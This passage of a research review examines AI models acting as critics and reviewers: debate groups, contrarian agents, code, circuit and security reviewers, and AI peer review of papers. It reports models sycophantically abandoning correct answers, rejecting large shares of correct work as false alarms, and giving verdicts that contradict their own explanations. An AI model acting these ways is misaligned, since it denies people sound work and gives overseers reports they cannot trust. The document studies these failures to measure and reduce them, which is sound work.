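In one of the exceptions, Terra had said that homosexuality was "not a moral issue". Inkling pointed out that people would ordinarily take the survey question to be about whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Qian thinks models rarely supply a missing consideration like this when they all work from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree. That proposal is untested here, though it fits the hidden-profile experiment with people, in which group members held different facts.

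Qian did not measure accuracy, because opinion questions have no correct answers. A recipient that kept its answer may have resisted a good argument or rightly ignored a bad one. Telling these apart requires questions with known answers.

### Contrarian agents on questions with known answers

On such questions, researchers have worried more about models that give in too easily. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) into groups of three, some made up of copies of one model. They compared each group's majority answer before discussion with its majority answer after two rounds. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on a test of common sense. It fell in seven groups on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics, and rose in the rest.

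Many of these changes are small enough to be chance, but some are large. One group fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. Wynn and colleagues report that models often moved from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning. Including more copies of the strongest model in a group did not reliably prevent a drop.

This seems to contradict Qian's finding that models rarely change their answers. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Wynn and colleagues presented the other answers as "additional advice" and asked for "an updated answer", which invites a change. Qian told the models they could keep their positions. Qian also used much newer models and questions that had no provably wrong answers.

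Two groups of researchers have tried to prevent this kind of collapse by making some of the models more willing to disagree. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for eight levels of agreeableness, from a "peacemaker" that put harmony ahead of accuracy to a "troublemaker" that reasoned independently and was willing to disagree. The troublemaker could still agree when it judged the other model to be right, so it was closer to a model that is free to object than to a devil's advocate.

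They first measured the problem without these instructions, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. On common-sense questions where the two models disagreed and at least one was right, fewer than one in five debates ended with both giving the correct answer. Models that abandoned correct answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores (correlation 0.90). This correlation is partly built in, because the model that assigned the scores was told to look for agents that changed their answers to match others.

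Yao and colleagues then varied how agreeable each model's persona was. Two copies of Qwen did worst on the common-sense questions when both were peacemakers, scoring 81.98%. Their best combination scored 83.87%, compared with 83.62% when neither had a persona. A pair of one Qwen and one Llama did best when both were troublemakers, which raised accuracy from 81.00% to 82.06%.

So telling models to be agreeable did harm, but telling them to be independent helped very little. Even these small gains may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best result from 45 combinations in one case and 81 in the other, and the best of so many will be partly luck. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, although the mixed pair did best on these questions when both models were troublemakers.

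Qwen answering alone scored 85.50%, higher than either pair of debaters did with its best personas. Adding a judge to choose between the two debaters helped more than any persona did, raising the Qwen pair to 86.65%. The personas mattered more on a harder test of general knowledge, where the mixed pair's best and worst persona combinations differed by 5.9 percentage points.

A planted critic had a larger effect in a medical system. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, studied groups of models that play medical specialists and answer multiple-choice clinical questions. They found that such groups often settle on an answer without discussion, which they call "silent agreement". This happened on at least 61% of difficult questions in two earlier systems.

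It is less clear that the silence caused the errors. In one of those systems, silent agreement occurred on 64% of the questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, and in 62% of the failures, so it was no more common among the failures than overall. In the other system, it was somewhat more common among the failures, at 68% compared with 61% overall.

Wang and colleagues added a "catfish agent" to break the silence. The name comes from a story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving. A moderator first rates the case's difficulty. On a simple case, the catfish reviews the moderator's diagnosis and comments only if it finds a meaningful problem. On an intermediate case, it joins the specialists and looks for missed diagnoses, weak justifications and faulty logic. On the hardest cases, it can move between teams and choose its own medical speciality. It can also decide to stay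 out, as it does at one point in a case about kidney disease.

The catfish is therefore partly an assigned critic and partly free to judge. Its role is to disrupt agreement, but it is supposed to look for an actual weakness first. Its tone becomes more forceful when the specialists agree quickly and uncritically.

Wang and colleagues tested what the catfish added by removing parts of it. With GPT-4o on difficult MedQA questions, the results were as follows.

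| Version of the system | Accuracy | Intermediate cases with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No catfish | 36% | 62% |
| Catfish advising the moderator only | 39% | 52% |
| Catfish in the team only | 44% | 33% |
| Catfish in both places, without adjusted tone | 45% | 23% |
| Catfish in both places, with adjusted tone | 50% | 17% |

The overall rise of 14 percentage points is substantial, and no version did worse than the system without a catfish. However, the test set seems to have contained only about 100 questions, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The number of cases the moderator rated as intermediate also varied from 30 to 43 across versions, so the silence figures don't describe the same cases each time.

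The choice of questions also gave the catfish an advantage. Models usually get these questions wrong, and GPT-4o alone answered only 32% of them correctly, so most agreements the catfish disturbed were probably mistaken, as in the hidden-profile experiment. The 14 points are also a net gain, which would be the same whether the catfish corrected 14 answers and spoiled none or corrected 24 and spoiled 10.

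The system was less impressive on the medical questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With GPT-4o it scored 28.8%, while a simpler method in which one model criticises and revises its own answer scored 34.2%. Wang and colleagues say multi-agent systems did poorly on these questions because many of the cases are simple and leave little to discuss.

A contrarian can do more damage if it has to defend a particular false answer. Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model calmly stated a true answer and another argued for a false one with confidence and emotion. The judge model often chose the false answer. Unlike the catfish, the second debater could not stay silent when the first was right.

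## How often does a model asked to find faults reject correct work?

The catfish experiment gave only the net change in accuracy, not how many right answers became wrong because of the critic. Programs are convenient for counting false alarms because a researcher can run them to check whether they work. Several experiments have therefore given models both correct and faulty programs and asked whether each was correct. None of the prompts required the model to object, so when a model rejected correct code, its objection was both genuine dissent and a false alarm.

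### Correct programs that models rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections. A model read the task description and one of the two programs, which it could not run, and said whether the program met the description.

They compared three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the second asked for a brief explanation after the answer. The longest asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. The false-alarm rates on the two larger collections, HumanEval and MBPP, were as follows.

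| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 59% | 56% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 61% | 48% | 74% |
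| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 75% | 92% | 88% |

Even when asked only for a verdict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Every model's false-alarm rate was higher with the longest prompt than with the shortest, but the increase varied a lot. GPT-4o's rate more than doubled, while Claude's rose by 10 points on HumanEval and 4 on MBPP. Asking for an explanation without a fix sharply raised the rates of GPT-4o and Llama but lowered Mistral's.

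GPT-4o missed fewer bugs as its false alarms increased. On MBPP, it approved 19 buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and almost none under the longest prompt, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each additional buggy program it caught, in a test where half the programs were buggy. If nine in ten programs were correct and its error rates stayed the same, there would be about 126 extra false alarms for each additional buggy program caught.

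Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. In nearly half, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14% they cited a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% they alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"), and in 12% they misread the description. Most of the alleged faults would have been serious if real, and complaints about style or speed were rare.

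A request for an explanation can change a verdict that comes before the explanation, because the model reads the request before it writes anything. The verdict can't draw on the explanation itself, since a language model writes from left to right. The longest prompt has instructions for handling a faulty program but none for a correct one, which may suggest that a fault is likely. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may imply different standards for the review. They used only one wording of each prompt, so some of the differences may be due to particular phrases.

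### Hardware reviewers and newer models

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models, some much newer, on code that describes digital circuits. Hardware teams have begun to ask models to review such code before running expensive simulations.

The test consists of 114 pairs of circuit modules written in Verilog. The modules in a pair share a specification, and simulation confirmed that one meets it and the other does not. In 97 pairs, the faulty module was a failed attempt by a code-writing model, and in the other 17, engineers inserted the fault by hand. The reviewing model saw one module at a time and couldn't simulate it.

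| Model | Bugs missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Of the 12 models, all but Llama missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. False-alarm rates varied far more, from 2% to 59%. In total, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

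One reviewer invented a fault by misapplying Verilog's rules about how many bits a value has, and so rejected a correct module. Other false alarms were based on timing or reset requirements that the specification did not contain. Some models also objected to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog.

Some current models reject little correct work. Of the 114 correct modules, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 15 while catching every bug. Both models are from late 2026, but GPT-5.4, also a recent model, rejected 29% of them. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering did not make it more accurate. The modules were short, at 6 to 134 lines, and most came from a public benchmark whose correct solutions may have been in the models' training data. The models did worse on modules from a newer source, although those were also longer.

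Mahmud found that in six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" module did the same as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs had produced half of the apparent misses. All 12 reviewers were marked wrong on one of the remaining modules, but its specification turned out not to match the reference solution. When every critic makes the same apparent mistake, the answer key may therefore be wrong.

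Planted errors can also make critics look better than they are. On 42 of the designs, Mahmud compared the code-writing models' real bugs with bugs planted by changing a single operation in the correct module. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Their false-alarm rates were almost the same, at 22% and 21%.

Mahmud also tested whether the reviewers rejected faulty modules for the right reason. Two other models, which could see both modules and the simulation results, checked the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the explanations they labelled false. Overall, 94% of the explanations identified the real defect, but Llama rejected 74% of the faulty modules and gave the right reason for only 41%.

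### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud's standard prompt had models give a verdict first and then a short reason. In 15 replies, the model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, had already approved a module when it wrote that the module computed the reverse of what the specification required and was therefore buggy.

A revised prompt told the model to trace the circuit step by step and give its reason before deciding. This made little difference to most models that already reasoned at length, but it changed the results of several others. The last column of the table shows d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the published rates.

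| Model | False-alarm rate, verdict first → reason first | Bugs missed, verdict first → reason first | d′, verdict first → reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% → 15.8% | 3.5% → 3.5% | 2.1 → 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% → 18.4% | 2.6% → 14.0% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% → 28.9% | 26.3% → 36.0% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

All four models rejected fewer correct modules, but only Gemma did so without missing more bugs, so it alone clearly got better at telling correct modules from faulty ones. Llama mainly became less ready to object. The two GPT models fall between Gemma and Llama, and most of their change seems to be a higher threshold for rejecting modules. That change was still useful, because their original threshold was so low that they rejected more than half of the correct modules. These d′ values are rough, since GPT-4.1's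 first figure depends on two missed bugs.

Mahmud tested the two changes separately on Gemma and the GPT models to find out which part of the new prompt was responsible. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict made the replies about three times as long and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Doing both raised accuracy by 13 points.

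This helps reconcile the result with Jin and Chen's, where asking for explanations often led to more false alarms. Their prompts put the verdict before the explanation, so the request could make a model more likely to report faults without letting it work through the program before answering.

Asking the same question several times did not help. When Mahmud took five answers per module from each of three models and used the majority verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. All five verdicts agreed on about 93% of the modules, so many false alarms would pass the stability test.

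The models could also distinguish correct modules from faulty ones better than their separate verdicts showed. When GPT-4.1 saw the modules one at a time, it judged both members of a pair correctly in 40% of pairs. When it saw the two together and had to say which met the specification, it chose the correct one in 62% of pairs, whichever came first. A general readiness to object matters less in a comparison because it applies to both modules. A reviewer with only one piece of work to judge can't make this comparison.

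### How wording and presentation move the threshold

In Jin and Chen's experiment, changing from the shortest prompt to the longest raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection rate on HumanEval from 91.5% to 94.5% and its false-alarm rate from 25.6% to 34.1%. Its d′ was about 2.0 with both prompts, so the longest prompt lowered the model's threshold for reporting a fault without improving its ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones.

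A critic's threshold can also change when its instructions stay the same. Chen and colleagues always gave five models the same role, an independent quality reviewer who knows that the assistant is sometimes wrong. The models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. In one of the 19 tasks, the user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service.

The researchers varied the procedural trace, which is the assistant's account of how it reached its answer. Some recommendations came with no trace, and others with a four-step summary. In the detailed trace, the assistant went through the requirements one by one and claimed that the restaurant met each of them. In the longest trace, it added that it had double-checked one specific requirement, which in the faulty recommendations was the one the restaurant did not meet.

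Such assurances made some models more likely to reject correct work. Between no trace and the longest one, the false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 37% to 58% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. It rose much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (from 22% to 30%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (from 26% to 37%).

The pooled results of the five models include the criterion c, which measures the threshold:

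c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A value of zero is neutral, and a more negative value means that the critic objects more readily.

| Trace | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra check | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

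Accuracy fell by 10 points but d′ did not, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones and had only become more suspicious. The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence that discrimination held is weaker than it looks in the table. The models missed only about four of roughly 285 errors when they saw no trace, and none when they saw the detailed trace. If they had still missed those four, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. A firmer test would need errors that the models often miss.

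Some of the rejections were also reasonable. In these trials the models saw excerpts from customer reviews that did not name the restaurant, and they cited the missing name in about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers labelled the excerpts, every model rejected correct work less often, but longer traces still affected three of them. Even with labels, Qwen's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 65% as the traces got longer. In many of the remaining objections, the models treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed to meet.

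Asking the critic how confident it is would have helped screen out Gemma's false alarms but would have done little for Qwen's. On a 100-point scale, Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected a recommendation than when it rightly accepted one. For Qwen, the difference was half a point.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of the request. They gave eight models 435 pieces of C and C++ code with known security flaws and 435 harmless counterparts. One prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and another asked it to "identify potential violations" of them. Both are natural ways to ask for the same review, but the second comes closer to telling the model to object.

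Asking models to find violations instead of asking for verification raised the detection rate by an average of 19.6 points and the false-alarm rate by an average of 18.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than average. Its detection rate rose by 17 points, while the share of harmless code it rejected rose by 23 points. Varying the author's reputation or the result of an earlier scan produced the same pattern. Across all the comparisons, each extra point of detection came with 0.994 extra points of false alarms.

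Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob, but the almost exact one-for-one exchange between misses and false alarms is probably partly due to how badly the models did on this test. Half the code in the set was flawed, and only about half of the models' objections were to flawed code, so an objection was almost no evidence of a flaw. When a critic performs near chance, lowering its threshold for objecting adds right and wrong objections at about the same rate. A critic that is better at telling flawed code from correct code can reduce one kind of error with a smaller increase in the other. With the reason-first prompt, for example, GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate fell by 39.5 points while its miss rate rose by only 7.

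Some of the extra detections also named the wrong flaw. One program could crash if two of its attributes had the same name, and GPT-5.2 called it safe under the neutral prompt. When the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, the model called it vulnerable because of a "potential dangling pointer" (a reference to memory that is no longer valid). The program had no such problem, but the verdict still counted as a correct detection. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable on nine flawed programs under this prompt. It identified the flaw correctly in two of them and partly in two more.

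### Critics that approve too much

The results so far suggest that models asked to check work are mostly too strict, but in other experiments they have been too lenient. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The problems were programming contest questions and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

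The critics' errors were mostly approvals of wrong answers rather than invented objections to right ones, especially on the puzzles. The models could solve roughly 60% to 74% of the problems themselves, so right answers probably outnumbered wrong ones, and the critics had more opportunities for false alarms than for misses. They therefore leaned towards approval more strongly than their error counts alone suggest.

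The critics were still useful in three of the five combinations of models. In these three, a judge that heard both the proposer and the critic approved wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than a judge that heard only the proposer, and it rejected right answers about as often. Critics that are free to agree can therefore help a judge catch errors without making it reject much more correct work. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no measurable difference.

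Wording can also make a critic too lenient. In another comparison, Shahriar and colleagues wrote in the prompt that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays from false alarms. This lowered the average detection rate on the C and C++ code by 25 points compared with a neutral prompt. A warning that a missed flaw could cause a security breach barely changed the average, perhaps because a model asked to review code for flaws already accounts for that danger.

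A model may also notice a problem and approve the work anyway. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for replies whose explanation contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o found 147 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in 88% of them Gemini had approved the program while describing a defect. It also found 61 among its own replies, and in 93% of those it had rejected a program while describing it as correct.

An instruction to look for faults may lead a model to report a fault that it would otherwise have noticed but not mentioned. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, asking for violations raised detection to 16 points above the neutral prompt, and some of the extra detections may have been faults the model would have noticed but not reported under the neutral prompt. But false alarms also rose, which suggests that many of the others were guesses. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to check whether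 each new objection names the real flaw.

### What decides which way a critic errs

The same model can lean towards approval on one task and towards rejection on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two critics on the grid puzzles, where the lean towards approval was strongest. But when it reviewed circuits, it raised six false alarms and missed one bug.

The source of the errors may explain this. Most of the faulty circuits came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older and weaker model, and Gemini could usually identify the faults. It missed few bugs, so most of its errors were bound to be false alarms. The puzzle answers came from Gemini itself, which could solve only 62.5% of the puzzles. When it proposed a wrong answer, it might also fail to spot the error as the critic.

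Models also differ in how readily they object on the same task. When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4.5 was too reluctant to accept correct answers to the puzzles, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many wrong ones. A prompt that suits one model may therefore not suit another, so it is safer to test the critic on both work known to be correct and work known to be faulty.

More capable critics are sometimes less sensitive to wording, but they aren't immune to it. Shahriar and colleagues found that an author's reputation affected the three commercial models they tested about a sixth as much as it affected the open ones. The effect of the task's framing differed much less between the two groups, and the prompt about avoiding delays lowered the commercial models' detection rates too. Wording also matters more when the fault is hard to see. Asking for violations raised detection by 11 points for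 flaws that require following a program's logic, but by 4 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern, most of which the models caught anyway.

A false alarm does less harm if somebody checks it before acting on it. The judges that benefited from Elasky and colleagues' critics usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a verdict. gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that did not benefit, checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those with one. In the rest of its correct verdicts with a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic had said.

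Software offers a more reliable check because the user can run the program. When a model rejected a program and supplied a fix, Jin and Chen filtered out false alarms by running both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. They overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, and let it stand if the original failed and the fix passed. The procedure resembles the correction test for genuine dissent, since a fix that doesn't change how the program behaves suggests that the original had no fault.

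The filter lowered the models' average false-alarm rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and no model's miss rate rose by more than 2.5 points. However, the filter relied partly on the same tests that established which programs were correct, and someone who has tests that good can run them without asking a critic.

For work without such tests, Jin and Chen suggest making the critic quote the requirement the program violates and give an input on which it fails. They did not test whether this reduces false alarms. It would at least make false alarms quicker to dismiss, because the user could run the program on that input.

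## What do AI critics find in real papers and software?

The programs and circuits in the experiments on false alarms were mostly short, and a test could settle whether each one worked. No single test covers all the claims in a scientific paper, and even a published paper may contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Researchers can still measure how well a critic does on papers by planting errors and counting how many it reports, or by checking each of its objections.

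### Planted errors in new papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 30 preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. Half were about astrophysics and half about machine learning. All appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model should have seen them.

The researchers made four copies of each preprint. They left one unaltered and had a model plant four errors in each of the others: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a "general" fault, such as a result that doesn't fit the method. Across the three altered copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. A subtle mathematical mistake might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might give a quantity impossible units. One preprint had too few equations to alter,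 which left 357 errors in total.

Twelve AI reviewers read the copies. Six were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each given both a short and a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report. The long one had 978 lines of instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general consistency. Two more reviewers used Claude Code, a program in which Claude Opus 4.7 can also run code and download papers. These eight reviewers found the following shares of the planted errors.

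| Reviewer | Astrophysics: short prompt | Astrophysics: long prompt | Machine learning: short prompt | Machine learning: long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Code | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini. The long prompt narrowed the gap because it helped the weaker models most. Its length was probably not why it helped, since a concise version gave GPT-5.5 a detection rate of 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, better than the long prompt in one field and worse in the other.

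Access to tools did Claude Code little good until the prompt told it what to check. The short-prompt and long-prompt versions used the same model and tools. With the short prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics preprint and replied without running any code, and in both fields it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics preprints, and its detection rate for wrong numbers in them rose from 42% to 91%.

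Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Skepthical, a reviewer they had built. It combines models from three developers and has to open the cited papers before it judges a citation. The next table compares it with the two strongest other reviewers, both using the long prompt. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
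|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% |
| Numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% |
| General faults | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% |

Opening the cited papers made a large difference to detecting citation errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning. The researchers think this is because the models had already learned the machine-learning literature. General knowledge was enough to detect about a third of the citation errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with about a tenth in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded the astrophysics papers too, but it never did.

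Skepthical and the two reviewers in the table found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, and almost every system found more as the errors became more obvious. A missed subtle error isn't always serious, because the subtle general faults included typos. Two small open models that other researchers had trained to review papers missed more than 95% of even the blatant errors, although one of them had learned from about 79,000 human reviews. A model can apparently learn to write text that resembles a review without learning to find mistakes, though these models' small size may also explain the result.

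### Objections to the unaltered copies

Zubeldia and colleagues used the unaltered copies to measure each reviewer's false-flag share. Excluding the two small open models, the share was below 9% for every system in astrophysics. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three that used the long prompt without tools.

These shares measure something different from the false-alarm rates in the code experiments, although they look much better. GPT-5.5 with the short prompt made 131 objections to the 15 machine-learning preprints, and 12 of those objections were false. That is a false-flag share of 9%, but almost one false objection per paper. The long prompt reduced the total to 69 and the false objections to 9, so there were fewer false objections per paper even though the false-flag share rose to 13%.

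The other objections were either correct or too ambiguous for the judges to settle. An unaltered paper could therefore still contain errors, and an editor who rejected every paper that drew an objection might have rejected them all.

Objections about mathematics were the least reliable. Judges found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the objections about general faults. The strongest systems were also good at finding planted mathematical errors, so a critic's mathematical objections need checking even when its detection rate is high. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics checker to decide which mathematical objections were false.

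The false-flag shares also leave out vague objections, because a model first picked out the comments that made a definite claim, and the judges didn't count ambiguous comments as false. If a critic had told the analyst with the checkout page that one week is a short trial, that remark might not have counted either way, though she would still have had to spend time on it. Models also did nearly all the judging. A person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper and didn't check the false flags.

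### Missing information

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found almost all the errors in his first attempt, so he had to start again. To make the errors harder to find, he deleted information as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

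The best system, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the errors. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Refine.ink, a more expensive commercial tool, caught 57 at about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions.

In one of the seven, the original authors had said whether they registered their plans in advance and that they reported every measure and every excluded participant. Litvak deleted both disclosures. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Nothing in the remaining text was false, so a critic could notice the gap only by knowing what such a paper ought to contain. A checklist of required disclosures might help, but he didn't test one.

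Litvak didn't measure false flags. He did count the comments, which gives some idea of the work involved in checking them.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended reasoning | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

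The systems that caught the most errors generally commented more, but extra comments didn't always help. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 192 more comments and caught five fewer errors. GPT-5.5 made about 50 to 70 comments per paper, about seven of which pointed to a planted error. Nobody had checked the original papers for faults, so some of the other comments may have identified real ones.

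### Why planted errors may mislead

A planted error often contradicts the text around it. If someone changes a number in the results, the abstract may still give the old one, and a critic can spot the mismatch without understanding the study. When authors make a real mistake early in their work, they may carry it through the whole paper, which is then internally consistent. Critics may therefore do worse on real errors than on planted ones, as Mahmud's circuit reviewers did.

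Researchers who test AI critics by planting errors in papers also choose how difficult those errors are to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors that undermined a central claim of a conference paper, then filtered out the trivial ones, leaving 713 altered papers. The best critic, GPT-5, ranked the error among its three most suspicious passages in 19% of the papers and among its top ten in 39%. Newer models have scored much higher on other tests, but part of the difference may come from the choice of errors.

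Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Litvak spread the errors in his test evenly over a list of categories. If omissions are much more common in practice than in his test, his systems would miss more errors than their scores suggest.

Some researchers have therefore collected errors that authors made themselves. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier collection, SPOT, in which people identified 91 errors in 83 papers. The answer key is reliable, but the collection is small because identifying the errors takes so much expert time.

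In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested five models from the first half of 2025 on a larger set of 245 papers, most of them in mathematics and physics. Their authors had withdrawn these papers from a public archive with a note naming a critical error. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, identifying the error given in the withdrawal note for about half of the papers.

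The other problems on the models' lists were less convincing. o3 reported an average of 4.8 problems per paper, almost the maximum, and two judge models both accepted only about 30% of them as real. Across the five models, this share ranged from 23% to 36%. Asking for a list of problems may encourage a model to fill it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 65% of the papers when it read them as PDFs, although every paper had a serious error.

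If all the rejected objections were wrong, 64% to 77% of the objections would be false, far above the figures Zubeldia and colleagues report for newer models. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and Abernethy accepted an objection only if both judges did, while Zubeldia and colleagues counted one as false only if it was clearly wrong. Zhang and Abernethy's judges also disagreed a lot, with one accepting 55% of o3's objections and the other 37%.

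The errors in these papers aren't a fair sample of natural errors, because somebody had already found them. The researchers also left out errors that a reader couldn't detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the authors' code. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder for a critic to find.

### Errors in published work

To find such errors, a critic has to read papers that nobody has marked as faulty. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models looked for "clear errors" in articles from eight journals. All three claimed to find them in most of the articles, and one did so in almost every article. A manual check of 30 articles found that some of the alleged errors weren't errors and that others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Only two of the 30 articles had a plausible, more serious error, and both cases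 were too complex to settle.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got better results with a more careful procedure. They had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, in 2,500 published papers on artificial intelligence. A second GPT-5 reviewer then checked each alleged mistake and removed those it judged false. They told both reviewers to ignore matters of opinion such as originality and writing quality.

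The system still reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, so readers could learn almost nothing about a paper from the fact that the system had objected to it. The individual objections were much more informative. The researchers examined 316 of them, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, so 17% were false flags.

One paper listed a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs of items as having 30 million. Another had a faulty proof that two different graphs can never produce the same output. Most of the confirmed mistakes were less important, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or mislead its readers. So about 27% of the objections they checked were both correct and potentially important.

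The researchers who built the system, rather than the papers' authors, confirmed these mistakes. They knew the system had flagged every item on their list, which may have made them more willing to agree. A stricter test would mix in unflagged passages or ask the original authors. The researchers measured missed errors separately by planting 90 mistakes in their own papers, and the system found 60% of them.

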